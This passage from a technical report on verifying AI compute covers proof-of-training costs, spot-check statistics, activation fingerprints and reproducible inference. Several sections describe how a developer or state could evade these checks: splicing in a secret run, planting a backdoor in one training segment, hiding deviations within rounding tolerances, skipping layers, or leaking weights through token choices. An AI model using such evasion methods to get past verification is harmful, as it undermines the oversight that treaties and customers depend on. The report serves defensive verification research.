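Training takes three times as many operations as the forward pass. If proving training also takes three times as long as proving the forward pass, the total is 9.5×10^12 GPU-seconds, or 2.6 billion GPU-hours. The training run itself took about 26 million GPU-hours, so proving it would take about 100 times as much GPU time.

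The factor of three applies to both the training and the proof, so it cancels out. The multiple is therefore the same as for inference on a busy chip.

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost $6.6 billion, compared with $60 million to $120 million for the training run. Meta's original cluster would take 18 years to produce the proof. Producing it in 67 days, as long as the training took, would require about 1.6 million chips, slightly more than the capacity of the largest data center known to Epoch AI.

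The assumption that training triples the proving time is a guess. Proving time depends mainly on roundings and lookups, and by a rough count the backward pass produces about as many values to round as the forward pass. That would make the factor closer to two than three. But gradients will probably need more digits than the 8-bit numbers in Solberg's inference proofs, and each extra digit adds lookups.

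Other assumptions make the estimate optimistic. It leaves out recursion and zero knowledge, and it assumes that a prover designed for a 32-billion-parameter model would be just as efficient on a much larger one. It also assumes that Meta could have trained the model in exact whole-number arithmetic without losing speed or accuracy, which nobody has shown at this scale.

VeriLoRA's measurements give a more pessimistic estimate. In tests by Xia and colleagues, proving a 2,048-token training step, including the backward pass, took 18 picoseconds per parameter per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Applied to the Llama run, these figures give multiples of about 1,200 and 800, although VeriLoRA trains only adapters and ran on an older chip.

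### The 500,000-fold estimate

In 2025, Baker and colleagues made a far higher back-of-the-envelope estimate for inference, an overhead of about 500,000 times. They assumed that zkLLM's 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model was the time to prove one token. They compared this with ordinary inference at 668 tokens per second on the same type of chip, which gives a ratio of about 536,000 (803 × 668).

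But the 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens. Correcting this lowers the multiple to 262, and other changes to the assumptions lower it to the estimate of 100.

| Assumption changed | Resulting multiple |
|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' original calculation | 536,000 |
| Count all 2,048 tokens in the proof | 262 |
| Compare with an A100 reading text at 41% of its peak speed, the share Meta's chips reached | 1,930 |
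| Replace zkLLM with a prover that takes 0.5 picoseconds | 32 |
| Compare with an H100 at the speed of the Llama run | 100 |
| Triple both the proof and the computation for training | 100 |

The token count therefore accounts for most of the gap. Provers have improved 60-fold since zkLLM, but a more demanding baseline offsets much of that gain. A chip generating 668 tokens per second with a 13-billion-parameter model uses less than 6% of its peak arithmetic speed, and training uses a much larger share.

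Baker and colleagues also object that existing proofs do not hide the model's architecture. Training proofs could expose more, since in zkDL the prover and verifier agree in advance on the network structure, the optimizer and the learning rates. A developer that treats these as trade secrets might refuse to take part even if the proof were free.

If proving a training step costs 100 times as much as running it, proving a single 16-million-token step would cost about $6,700 in chip time. Proving one step in a thousand would add about 10% to the computing cost of the run.

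## How much of a run must be spot-checked?

Whether checking one step in a thousand is enough depends on how many steps a cheater has to falsify. A few hundred random checks will probably catch a developer who falsified 1% of a run, but will almost certainly miss a single falsified step.

### The odds of catching a false step

Suppose that a fraction f of the steps in a training record is false, and that a false step always fails when the verifier checks it. A randomly chosen step is honest with probability 1 − f. If the verifier checks k random steps, all of them are honest with probability (1 − f)^k, so it finds at least one false step with probability

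1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10% of the steps are false, ten random checks will find at least one false step with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Setting 1 − 0.9^k equal to a chosen level of confidence and solving for k gives the number of checks needed.

| Share of steps that are false | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

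The length of the run does not appear in the formula. If 1% of the steps are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the run has 100,000 steps or 1.1 million. A verifier who never checks the same step twice needs slightly fewer checks, but the difference only matters for short runs. For a run of 1,000 steps, 258 checks would be enough.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on networks with up to 500,000 parameters. In some runs, the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the record with copies of the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier then reran ten random segments of 50 steps each. When 10% of the run was fabricated, the formula predicted that 35% of these runs would escape detection, and 31–49% did, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fabricated, the formula predicted 3%, and 2–4% escaped detection.

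The 49% was mostly bad luck. Of the 45 runs, 22 escaped detection, 21 of them because the sample missed the fabricated part. In the remaining escape, the verifier repeated the segment in which training had stopped, after 35 of its 50 steps, but the mismatch was smaller than the tolerance that Nguyen and colleagues allow for GPU rounding differences.

Tolerances therefore increase the number of checks needed. If a false step fails a check only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, point out that a cheater could also hide a small deviation within the tolerance at every step. Their verifier adds up the tolerated differences and rejects the run when the total exceeds a limit.

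### What a sample costs

If each check takes m times as much computation as the step it checks, checking k of a run's N steps adds a total overhead of (k ÷ N) × m, leaving aside any slowdown of the run itself. For example, proving 300 steps of a million at 100 times their original computation adds 300 ÷ 1,000,000 × 100 = 3% to the run's computation. The next table applies this formula to a run of a million steps and 95% detection.

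| Share of false steps to detect | Checks | Overhead of re-execution (m = 1) | Overhead of proof (m = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.3% | 30% |

For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 299 steps would take half an hour on Meta's original cluster, or 16 hours on a trusted cluster of 512 chips that worked as efficiently. Proving the same steps would cost about $2 million. Spot-checking saves much less on short runs. For a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, 299 proofs would cost three times as much as the run itself.

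These figures hold only if the verifier can start from any step it picks. If the developer keeps a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, the verifier has to repeat 1,000 steps for each check, and 299 checks cover 27% of Llama's run. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this recomputation but take up more storage.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest test of sampled re-execution so far, on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. The system replays 1% of updates, and its detection rates closely matched the theory. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer than usual. Replaying 1% of the updates should add only about 1%, so most of the slowdown presumably comes from copying and fingerprinting the weights at every update. The replays run on the trainer's own machines, inside obfuscated software. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter this software,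 but rival states would be unlikely to accept that assumption.

### One altered step in a million

If only one of Llama's 1.1 million steps is false, 299 random checks have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of finding it. Detecting it with 95% probability would require checking 95% of the run. With 299 checks, a developer could falsify 188 steps and still avoid detection 95% of the time.

Some kinds of cheating need very few training steps. Liu and Sharma cite Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned texts needed to compromise a language model is nearly constant. One of Llama's 16-million-token batches holds about 2,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, so a poisoner might not need many batches. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trainer who plants a backdoor in a single segment. In their small runs, the spot-check sample would include that segment only 1.5–12% of the time.

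A single false step could hide an entire undeclared run, so the share of false steps is a poor guide to how serious a violation is. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which a cheater presents pieces of different training runs as one. Under a treaty that limits training compute, for example, a developer could train honestly for a while, swap in weights from a much longer secret run, and then continue honestly. Every recorded step except the swap would reproduce correctly, and Baker and colleagues conclude that random sampling would be unlikely to detect it.

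### Making cheating harder to hide

The formula holds only if the developer commits to the whole record before anyone draws the sample. A developer that knows the sample in advance can compute those steps honestly and falsify the rest. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the developer publishes a Merkle root for each epoch (one pass through the training data). The verifier then selects segments using a random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

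Even this design has a loophole if the total number of checks is fixed. If that number is ten, then once the verifier has revealed the tenth segment to be checked, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently, with the same probability, whether to check each segment, so that the draws in one epoch don't help the trainer predict later ones.

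If the developer chose the sample by hashing its own record, as a prover does under Fiat–Shamir, it could keep changing harmless details and rehashing until a false record passed. A false record with a 5% chance of passing would need only about 20 attempts on average. To keep the detection rate at 95%, the sample must be chosen by a verifier or by a public source of randomness that the developer cannot retry.

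Linking the steps through their commitments, as in a proof of training, prevents a developer from committing to one run and releasing the model from another, as long as the verifier also compares the last commitment with the released model. The linking takes little enough computation to do for every step. Liu and Sharma further reduce the computation needed for the fingerprints by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed thin matrix and hashing the much smaller result. The verifier must also check the starting weights, because a developer could begin with a model it had already trained in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest generating the initial weights from an agreed random seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them.

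A developer can still satisfy the links by recording one false step that leads from the declared weights to the secret ones. But the weights would then change abruptly, and the verifier can look for jumps at every step without repeating any training. Baker and colleagues list this test, which comes from Choi and colleagues, as a possible safeguard. To pass it, the cheater has to spread the change over many steps, which makes random sampling more effective. Researchers have tested such safeguards only in a few experiments, so it isn't clear how many steps a skilled cheater would need.

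The verifier can also check the most important steps more often. Suppose a run has a million steps and the verifier uses half of its 300 checks on the 1,000 most important ones. The chance of catching a single false step among those 1,000 rises from 0.03% to 15%. If 1% of the remaining steps were false, the other 150 checks would still have a 78% chance of catching at least one.

Weighting the checks toward certain steps helps only if those steps matter more to the cheater, since a cheater who knows the weighting can cheat on the others. In fine-tuning experiments by Ge and colleagues, a false gradient changed the final model most when it came 10% of the way through training for GPT-2 and 20% for RoBERTa, another language model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for customers of fine-tuning and inference services, also recommends adapting the sample to the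 threat.

### Sampling chips as well as steps

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed sampling chips to find runs that a developer never declared. Each AI chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training transcript that explained them. The verifier would then rerun the training segments between some of the transcript's checkpoints.

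Shavit's worked figures are for a 90% chance of detection over 30 days, with each chip storing an average of 0.1 snapshots per day. If snapshots happen at random times, a chip that spends all 30 days on an undeclared run stores at least one fingerprint of it with probability 1 − e^−3, or 95%. Suppose the run uses 16,384 chips, like Meta's, in a country with 1.64 million. Each inspected chip then has a 0.95% chance (1% × 95%) of revealing the run, so by the same detection formula, 242 inspections give a 90% chance of detection. If the country had ten times as many chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,400, because the same run would use a smaller share of them.

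Scher and Thiergart later extended Shavit's scheme, using partial re-running for "compute accounting". Data centers keep a register of what their chips have done, the verifier re-runs random parts of the recorded work, and the two sides check whether enough chip time is left over for a prohibited run. The accounting is complicated because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5×10^25, so the verifier has to decide whether the extra operations were legitimate. Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and that a data center trusted by both sides would take one to six.

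Baker and colleagues also want evidence that the developer could not have produced the record without doing the training. Their example is "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. Every step would reproduce perfectly, so checking more steps would not help. They suggest checking that the code has the structure of gradient descent, that the initial weights and data order are random, and that the developer had no spare computing power to forge a record. They say it is unclear which combination of these checks would be enough.

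### Does a high chance of detection deter cheating?

Shavit's scheme assumes a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) defines this as a party that exploits any gaps in monitoring but complies when detection is likely.

Let G be the gain from successful cheating, P the penalty for getting caught and d the probability of detection. If a cheater who gets caught keeps none of the gain, cheating is better on average than complying when (1 − d)G is greater than dP. The gain therefore has to be more than 19 times the penalty at 95% detection, and more than nine times at Shavit's 90%.

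That might deter a company that could lose its license. It is less likely to deter a state that expects a decisive military advantage, and Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert verification. If cheating is detected only after training has finished, the state also keeps the model, so cheating is worthwhile whenever G is greater than dP. At 95% detection, the penalty needed for deterrence is then 20 times as large as it would be if the state lost the model when caught.

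*Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that the odds of catching a cheater in a single round understate how much repeated checks deter cheating. A provider with a 10% chance of getting caught each month would have an 88% chance of getting caught within 20 months. But this applies only to cheating that has to continue, because somebody who needs to train just one prohibited model faces the 10% chance once.

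Ge and colleagues tested whether a small amount of cheating is worth the risk. They studied differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out. The cheater falsified 50 steps, timed to help the most. For the language models, this was less than 1% of the steps. Cheating improved the results by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the other. Checking 6% of the steps would catch this cheater 95% of the time.

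But the cheaters in these attacks were only trying to improve the model. Ge and colleagues also calculate that, in the worst case, a cheater who used the false steps to expose one person's data could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. A cheater with that goal, or one planting a backdoor, has good reason to risk a few false steps.

Deterrence also requires a penalty for failing a check, but the developer may blame a failure on faulty hardware. At the rate Meta reported, silent data corruption would affect about seven steps in the Llama run, and a sample of 300 steps would have only a 0.2% chance of including one of them. After a mismatch, the verifier could check more steps, since faulty chips could explain one false step but not 11,000.

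## Which cheap checks avoid a full proof, and what do they miss?

A full proof covers every value in a computation, and the best provers still take roughly 50 to 100 times as long as the inference they prove. A customer who only wants to know whether a provider served the right model can check much less of the computation. Researchers have developed several checks for inference that take less computation than a full proof, including one that adds no work for the provider. These checks allow small differences and catch only cheating that affects the part of the computation they examine.

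### Fingerprints of the activations

A verifier who holds the weights can run the model on a finished reply and compare the results with a record from the provider. This takes less chip time than producing the reply, because a model reads tokens faster than it generates them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says that reading is often three to five times as fast. The activations (the numbers that pass between layers) take up too much space for the provider to store in full. An ordinary hash of them would be small enough, but different chips round differently and one changed bit changes the whole hash, so the hashes of two honest runs may not match.

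*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. In a test on 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the provider's and verifier's activations at the 2,048th token had the same exponent (the power of two in a floating-point number) for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

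Storing each activation with its position would take six bytes per activation. The provider instead computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 position-activation pairs and stores its 128 coefficients, at two bytes each. With two more bytes for the modulus, a fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about eight per token. A service that answers a billion requests of 4,096 tokens a day would produce at most 33 terabytes of fingerprints daily, compared with 63 petabytes of Sable proofs.

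Ong and colleagues changed the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, and TOPLOC caught every change without a false alarm. It also accepted honest replies when the provider and verifier used different chips or different attention code. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on text that untrusted computers generated and validators checked with TOPLOC. The validators can check a batch up to 100 times faster than the provider generated it, and they can save more time by checking only a random sample.

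TOPLOC accepts a reply with up to 38 differing exponents among the 128, even though honest replies in the Llama test averaged fewer than one. The threshold is this high because it has to cover the worst honest case across models, chips and software. Karvonen and colleagues say that this approach fails to detect small deviations such as quantization (storing numbers at lower precision). They instead set a threshold for each model by running it on trusted hardware.

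The Activation-DiFR fingerprint compresses a model's activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. After two output tokens, it distinguishes a model with 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a quantized sample gets a more suspicious score than an honest one over 999 times in 1,000. It needs 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints for the same accuracy.

A customer without the weights needs outside help to use a fingerprint. In *SVIP* (2024), a trusted party trains a small extra network for each model to map the model's last activations to a label that depends on the prompt and a secret. *FlashProve-Next* reports SVIP's error rates as below 5% for missed substitutions and below 3% for false accusations. Ong and colleagues object that a provider could learn the secret by signing up as a client. The trusted party has to keep changing the secret to prevent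 this.

Fingerprints also cannot show that the model generated the text, however well the thresholds are set. A provider can write any text it likes, run the correct model on it and submit the resulting activations, and the fingerprint will match perfectly.

### Comparing tokens from the same random seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with a second method, Token-DiFR, which checks how the provider chose each token. Most serving software adds a random number to every possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so only rounding can make their choices differ.

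The verifier measures how far the provider's token scores below the token the verifier would have picked. If the verifier's two highest scores are 7.31 for "cat" and 7.30 for "dog", then "dog" has a gap of 0.01, which rounding could explain, but a token that scored 4.2 has a gap of about 3.1. A single token is rarely conclusive, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, while the activation fingerprint needed two. On Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect subtler changes, such as a sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens) of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

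The provider does no extra computing and sends no extra data for this check. If the verifier rereads one reply in a hundred, using a third to a fifth of the computing needed to generate it, checking adds 0.2–0.3% to the service's computing. For public models, customers can run the check without the provider's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness.

The verifier still needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which a customer of a closed model does not have. An inspectorate with a trusted cluster could have all three. The seed must also be outside the provider's control, as it is in Sable, so that the provider cannot redraw it.

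### Random paths through a committed trace

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client can check a reply without holding the weights. The provider publishes a Merkle root of the weights in advance and commits to the trace of the computation after each reply. The client then sends random numbers that select a path of values from the output back to the prompt, where each value is an input to the one before it. For each value on the path, the provider opens the commitments to all of its inputs and the weights that combine them. The client repeats these small calculations and rejects the reply if any result is wrong. The client has to choose the path live so that the provider cannot keep retrying until it gets a path that passes.

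Checking a path through every layer works better than checking scattered points. Related models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so scattered checks might test only those layers and find nothing wrong. The path also ends at the client's prompt, which the provider cannot alter.

In a test with Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the path took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The path proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and roughly half of it consists of weights and their openings. It is not zero-knowledge, so repeated checks would gradually reveal a secret model. The measured trace covered only 64 tokens, but hashing should take less than half a second at 4,096 tokens.

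The protocol's security depends on trace separation, Anchuri and colleagues' term for the assumption that two models with substantially different outputs also have substantially different internal values. A random path must also be likely to encounter those differences. The analysis covers a provider that runs another model and honestly commits to that model's trace.

Anchuri and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5%. The average difference in activations grew from 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces by optimization, and none of about 3.5 million test paths came closer than 0.37 to the genuine values.

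The experiments provide indirect evidence because they measure distance from the genuine model's activations, which the client never sees. The client can only test whether each opened value follows from its inputs. If a provider inserts false values in one layer and computes the rest with the correct weights, every check passes except the one where the false values enter.

A provider that alters a single value is much harder to catch. Anchuri and colleagues show that checking one path detects the change with a probability of at most 1/N, where N is the width of the widest layer. Even with N at 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, a 95% chance of detection would require about 12,300 paths, based on the formula for random sampling. At 3.4 megabytes each, the paths would take up 42 gigabytes if they shared no data. For language models, security against a provider that can forge any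 trace remains an open problem.

### Proving random blocks of ordinary inference

*FlashProve-Next* combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the provider can keep its weights and even its architecture secret. The provider doesn't need an integer model. It serves replies in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product. After the reply, it commits to this record and proves a random sample of blocks, weighted toward those that take more compute.

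Each proof recomputes one block from the inputs the serving software used and checks that the recorded output lies within a rounding tolerance. The provider commits in advance to the rules for each operation that determine this tolerance. Because every block starts from its own recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next.

The number of samples depends on how much wrong computation the verifier is willing to miss. If half of it is wrong, ten random samples will all be correct about once in 1,000 attempts. But the provider derives the sample by hashing and can retry in private, so *FlashProve-Next* allows for 2^64 attempts. With 105 samples, the chance that any of those attempts avoids all the wrong computation is at most 2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41, which meets the target of 2^-40. Prompt processing, reply generation and the choice of tokens each need their own 105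 samples, for a total of 315. Catching a provider when 10% of the computation is wrong, instead of 50%, raises the total to 2,073 samples and multiplies the proving time by about 6.6.

If an outside party supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, 153 samples are enough to meet a weaker target of 2^-20 at the 50% threshold. The following timings are all measurements.

| Model and version | Samples | Chip | Total proving time | Multiple of single-user inference |
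|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | about 1,009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | about 103 |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | not reported |

So far, relative to inference time, proving a sample of blocks in a tiny model takes at least as long as proving every operation in a large model with Sable or FlashProve. The comparison would be worse if the baseline were a busy server. Six samples for the 4-billion-parameter model show that the software runs, but they provide little assurance.

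The case for using the proof on larger models rests on estimates. The number of samples does not grow with the model, and the proof only has to open the weights it touches. *FlashProve-Next* estimates that opening the weights of a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters would take about 110 million committed values, compared with 1.47 billion for the entire newer proof for Qwen3-0.6B. A 32,768-token proof for Qwen3-0.6B would need an estimated 5.2 to 6.6 billion values, about as many as the first version used for 152 tokens.

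Nobody has yet produced a full proof of this kind with hidden weights for a model of 30 billion parameters or more. The faster version also lacks a complete security analysis.

Recording the values also reduced Qwen3-4B's serving throughput by 1–13%, depending on the number of users and the length of the text. *FlashProve-Next* suggests proving at most 1% of replies. If proving a reply takes 103 times as much computing as generating it, proving 1% would roughly double the service's computing.

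### Verification from private computation

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on services that already hide the customer's prompt from the provider. One way to hide it is secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each process a scrambled share of the data and none can read it. Because the provider cannot read the prompt, it cannot tell which parts are a test.

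The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the attention rules so that these tokens do not affect the real text. The provider returns the model's scores for every position, and the customer compares the scores for the test tokens with a list that a trusted party computed in advance. For a 128-token prompt, the three tokens add about 2% to the computation.

The comparison is very sensitive. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9 across the whole vocabulary and all three tokens. A single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit quantization by at least 3,499.

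But a provider can skip some tokens and still pass if none of them is a test. If it skips one of 131 tokens at random, it passes 98% of the time. A second protocol prevents this by mixing one of 100 secret noise patterns into the real tokens, and the customer tries to recognize the pattern in the output. Recognition is about 99% accurate. If errors at different positions were independent and the customer required a match at all 128 positions, an honest provider would fail 72% of the time, so a workable version would have to tolerate some mismatches.

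These protocols add little overhead only for customers who would use private inference anyway. With a two-party system called SIGMA, Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100. Pal and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, but their zkLLM times rise in proportion to the length of the reply, as if every token needed its own proof. One proof can cover the whole finished text. For a model this size, zkLLM would take about 25 minutes to prove 2,048 tokens, less than the 38 minutes SIGMA took to produce 100.

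The guarantee also fails if colluding parties own all the computers in the private computation. A state that owned all of them could read the prompt and find the test tokens.

### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | Who must hold the weights | Smallest deviation detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token; the verifier rereads the reply | Verifier | Changed prompt or numerical precision |
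| Activation-DiFR | 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints; the verifier rereads the reply | Verifier | 4-bit weights, from 2 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing for the provider; the verifier rereads the reply | Verifier, who also needs the prompt and seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, from a few thousand tokens |
| SVIP | Training an extra network for each model | Trusted party that trains the network | Substituted model, with under 5% missed |
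| Random paths | 5.8 ms and 3.4 MB for Llama-2-7B | Provider only, but proofs reveal some weights | Base model in place of its chat version |
| FlashProve-Next | About 103 times inference for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 153 samples | Provider only | 8-bit weights |
| Tests hidden by private computation | About 2% on top of private inference, which took 22 s per token | Weights are public; a trusted party prepares the test answers | One step of fine-tuning |

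The same-seed comparison is the best value for an inspectorate that can hold the weights on a trusted machine, because it adds almost nothing to the cost and also checks the choice of tokens. When the weights must stay with the provider, none of these methods is yet both cheap and strong.

### How much room does the tolerance leave?

The usual dishonest ways of saving money produce results that are far from honest ones. When *FlashProve-Next* tested 8-bit weights on Qwen3-0.6B, the typical error in the affected blocks was 55 to 312 times the permitted error. None of the roughly 390,000 honest blocks from two small models exceeded its tolerance.

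The result depends a lot on where in the model the verifier checks. When the test examined every matrix product, it flagged all the quantized products, which made up 68% of the computation in the 8-bit model. When it examined only the end of each layer, the tolerance had to cover all the operations within the layer, and the flagged share fell to 3.3%. Allowing more kinds of hardware also widens the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues had trouble detecting the higher temperature on a mixture-of-experts model when both A100 and H200 chips were allowed.

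Cheating designed to stay within the tolerance is a more serious problem. *FlashProve-Next* tested a cheat that skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs of the skipped blocks. Those blocks passed because zero times any weight is zero. The cheat saved 38% of the computation, but the original rules flagged only 0.01% of the computation. The revised rules count a block as bad if any block feeding into it, up to three levels back, is bad. They flag 99% in the same test. A more elaborate version, which blanks out the prompt above a certain layer, could still save an estimated 70% of the work on the prompt with only about 4% flagged. *FlashProve-Next* treats this version as out of scope.

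With long texts, an even simpler way to save computing is to drop most of the earlier tokens. Attention gives them so little weight that dropping them changes the output by less than rounding might. In tests with 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to drop could have avoided 52–55% of the computing while staying within half the tolerance. Recording one more number for each token and attention head lowered the avoidable share to 33–37%. A real provider would save less because it would have to guess which tokens to drop.

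An intruder could cheat to smuggle out stolen weights rather than to save computing. Suppose the verifier would accept any of three tokens at 2% of positions, roughly the variation that Karvonen and colleagues found among honest runs. Someone who controls the server could use those choices to hide up to 0.03 bits per token, or 4 gigabytes in a trillion tokens, without the customer noticing.

A developer could also poison the weights. *FlashProve-Next* cites work by Wang, Yang and colleagues in which a poisoned model gives different outputs depending on harmless rounding differences. Two runs of that model could both be within the tolerance and still behave differently, so a risk evaluation on the inspector's machine might miss behavior that appears on the provider's.

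These gaps are mostly acceptable for a customer worried about getting a cheaper model than the one they paid for, but a state checking a rival has to assume that the rival will look for the gaps. Karvonen and colleagues note that the tolerance is unnecessary if both sides fix the model, software and type of chip and use code that always adds numbers in the same order, because the verifier can then demand an exact match.

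## What does it cost to make a computation repeatable?

A computation is repeatable if a second run matches the first in every bit. Making training repeatable slowed it by 1.6–8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. Repeatable inference takes about a third longer in a widely used serving engine, but a provider can avoid this slowdown by recording how many requests it processed together. These figures apply when the prover and the verifier use the same type of chip. Matching results across different types adds much more overhead.

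### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the numbers 10^8, −10^8 and 10^-6. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding the third gives 10^-6. But if the computer adds 10^8 and 10^-6 first, the small number is lost to rounding, because 32-bit numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart. Subtracting 10^8 then leaves 0.

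Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits the work among many parallel processors, and several choices affect the order in which it adds the terms.

One factor is the kernel, the program that carries out an operation on the GPU. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and pick one according to the shapes of the matrices. The batch size changes those shapes, so a server may use one kernel for a request on its own and another for the same request batched with seven others. The type of chip also matters, because its matrix units add several products at once in an order fixed in the hardware. The parallel layout matters when several chips each compute part of a sum and then combine their results.

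If all these choices stay the same, most kernels give the same result every time. The exceptions are kernels that use atomic additions, in which parallel threads add their results to a shared memory location as they finish. The finishing order depends on things like clock speed, temperature and memory traffic, so the result can change from run to run on the same chip with the same input.

Most of the variation that users see comes from changes in batch size rather than from the order in which threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) points out that the kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic. Answers still vary because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A verifier who knows the batch size can reproduce the answer, but no practical record would let them reproduce the order in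 which threads finish.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Batch-invariant kernels add the terms for each request in the same order, regardless of how many requests the server handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a 2,048-token prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials with ordinary kernels and only one with batch-invariant kernels.

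Sources differ on how much Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic kernels slow inference. Cankaya reports a throughput loss of about 20%, which probably refers to matrix multiplication alone. A forum post with the same title as the lab's article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives 26 seconds for ordinary inference and 42 seconds for the deterministic version, which is 62% longer. LMSYS cites the same slowdown.

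In tests of Qwen3-8B on one H200, SGLang's deterministic mode took 24–46% longer than its ordinary mode across two attention libraries, with an average of 34%. LMSYS attributes most of the slowdown to unoptimized kernels and aims to bring it below 20%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) suggests that a much smaller slowdown is possible. It describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model with "minimal performance overhead", and negligible overhead for generating tokens, but gives no percentage. For attention, DeepSeek uses two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One handles each sequence on a single processor within the GPU, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to keep all the processors busy, and the other handles the remaining cases. Batch invariance is less mature in public software. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that may reduce performance.

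### Recording the batch size instead

Cankaya reproduced inference without changing the kernels or using special settings for determinism. The experiments ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, two common programs for running models. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip type, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size stayed the same. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did an H100 and an H200, whose matrix units work the same way. Batch size affected the results, but the contents of the other requests in the batch did not.

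To allow a later replay, a provider must record one extra whole number for each forward pass. If the server reads some prompts while generating replies to others in the same pass, it must also record their lengths. The verifier needs a copy of the exact software, including any custom kernels, because a version change can alter the computation. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

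Some models that store their weights as low-precision integers could not be replayed, because the kernels that unpack the weights used atomic additions. Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with another. Of the mixture-of-experts models that Cankaya tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results, for the same reason.

Requiring an exact match can reveal cheating that a tolerance would hide. When Cankaya compared results from an A100 and an H100, changing the batch size made no more difference than changing the chip. A provider could therefore add extra requests to its batches undetected if the verifier used another type of chip and allowed for rounding. Batch-invariant kernels also hide extra requests, because their results do not depend on the batch size. Even with ordinary kernels, batch size stopped affecting the results of processing the prompt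 when the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

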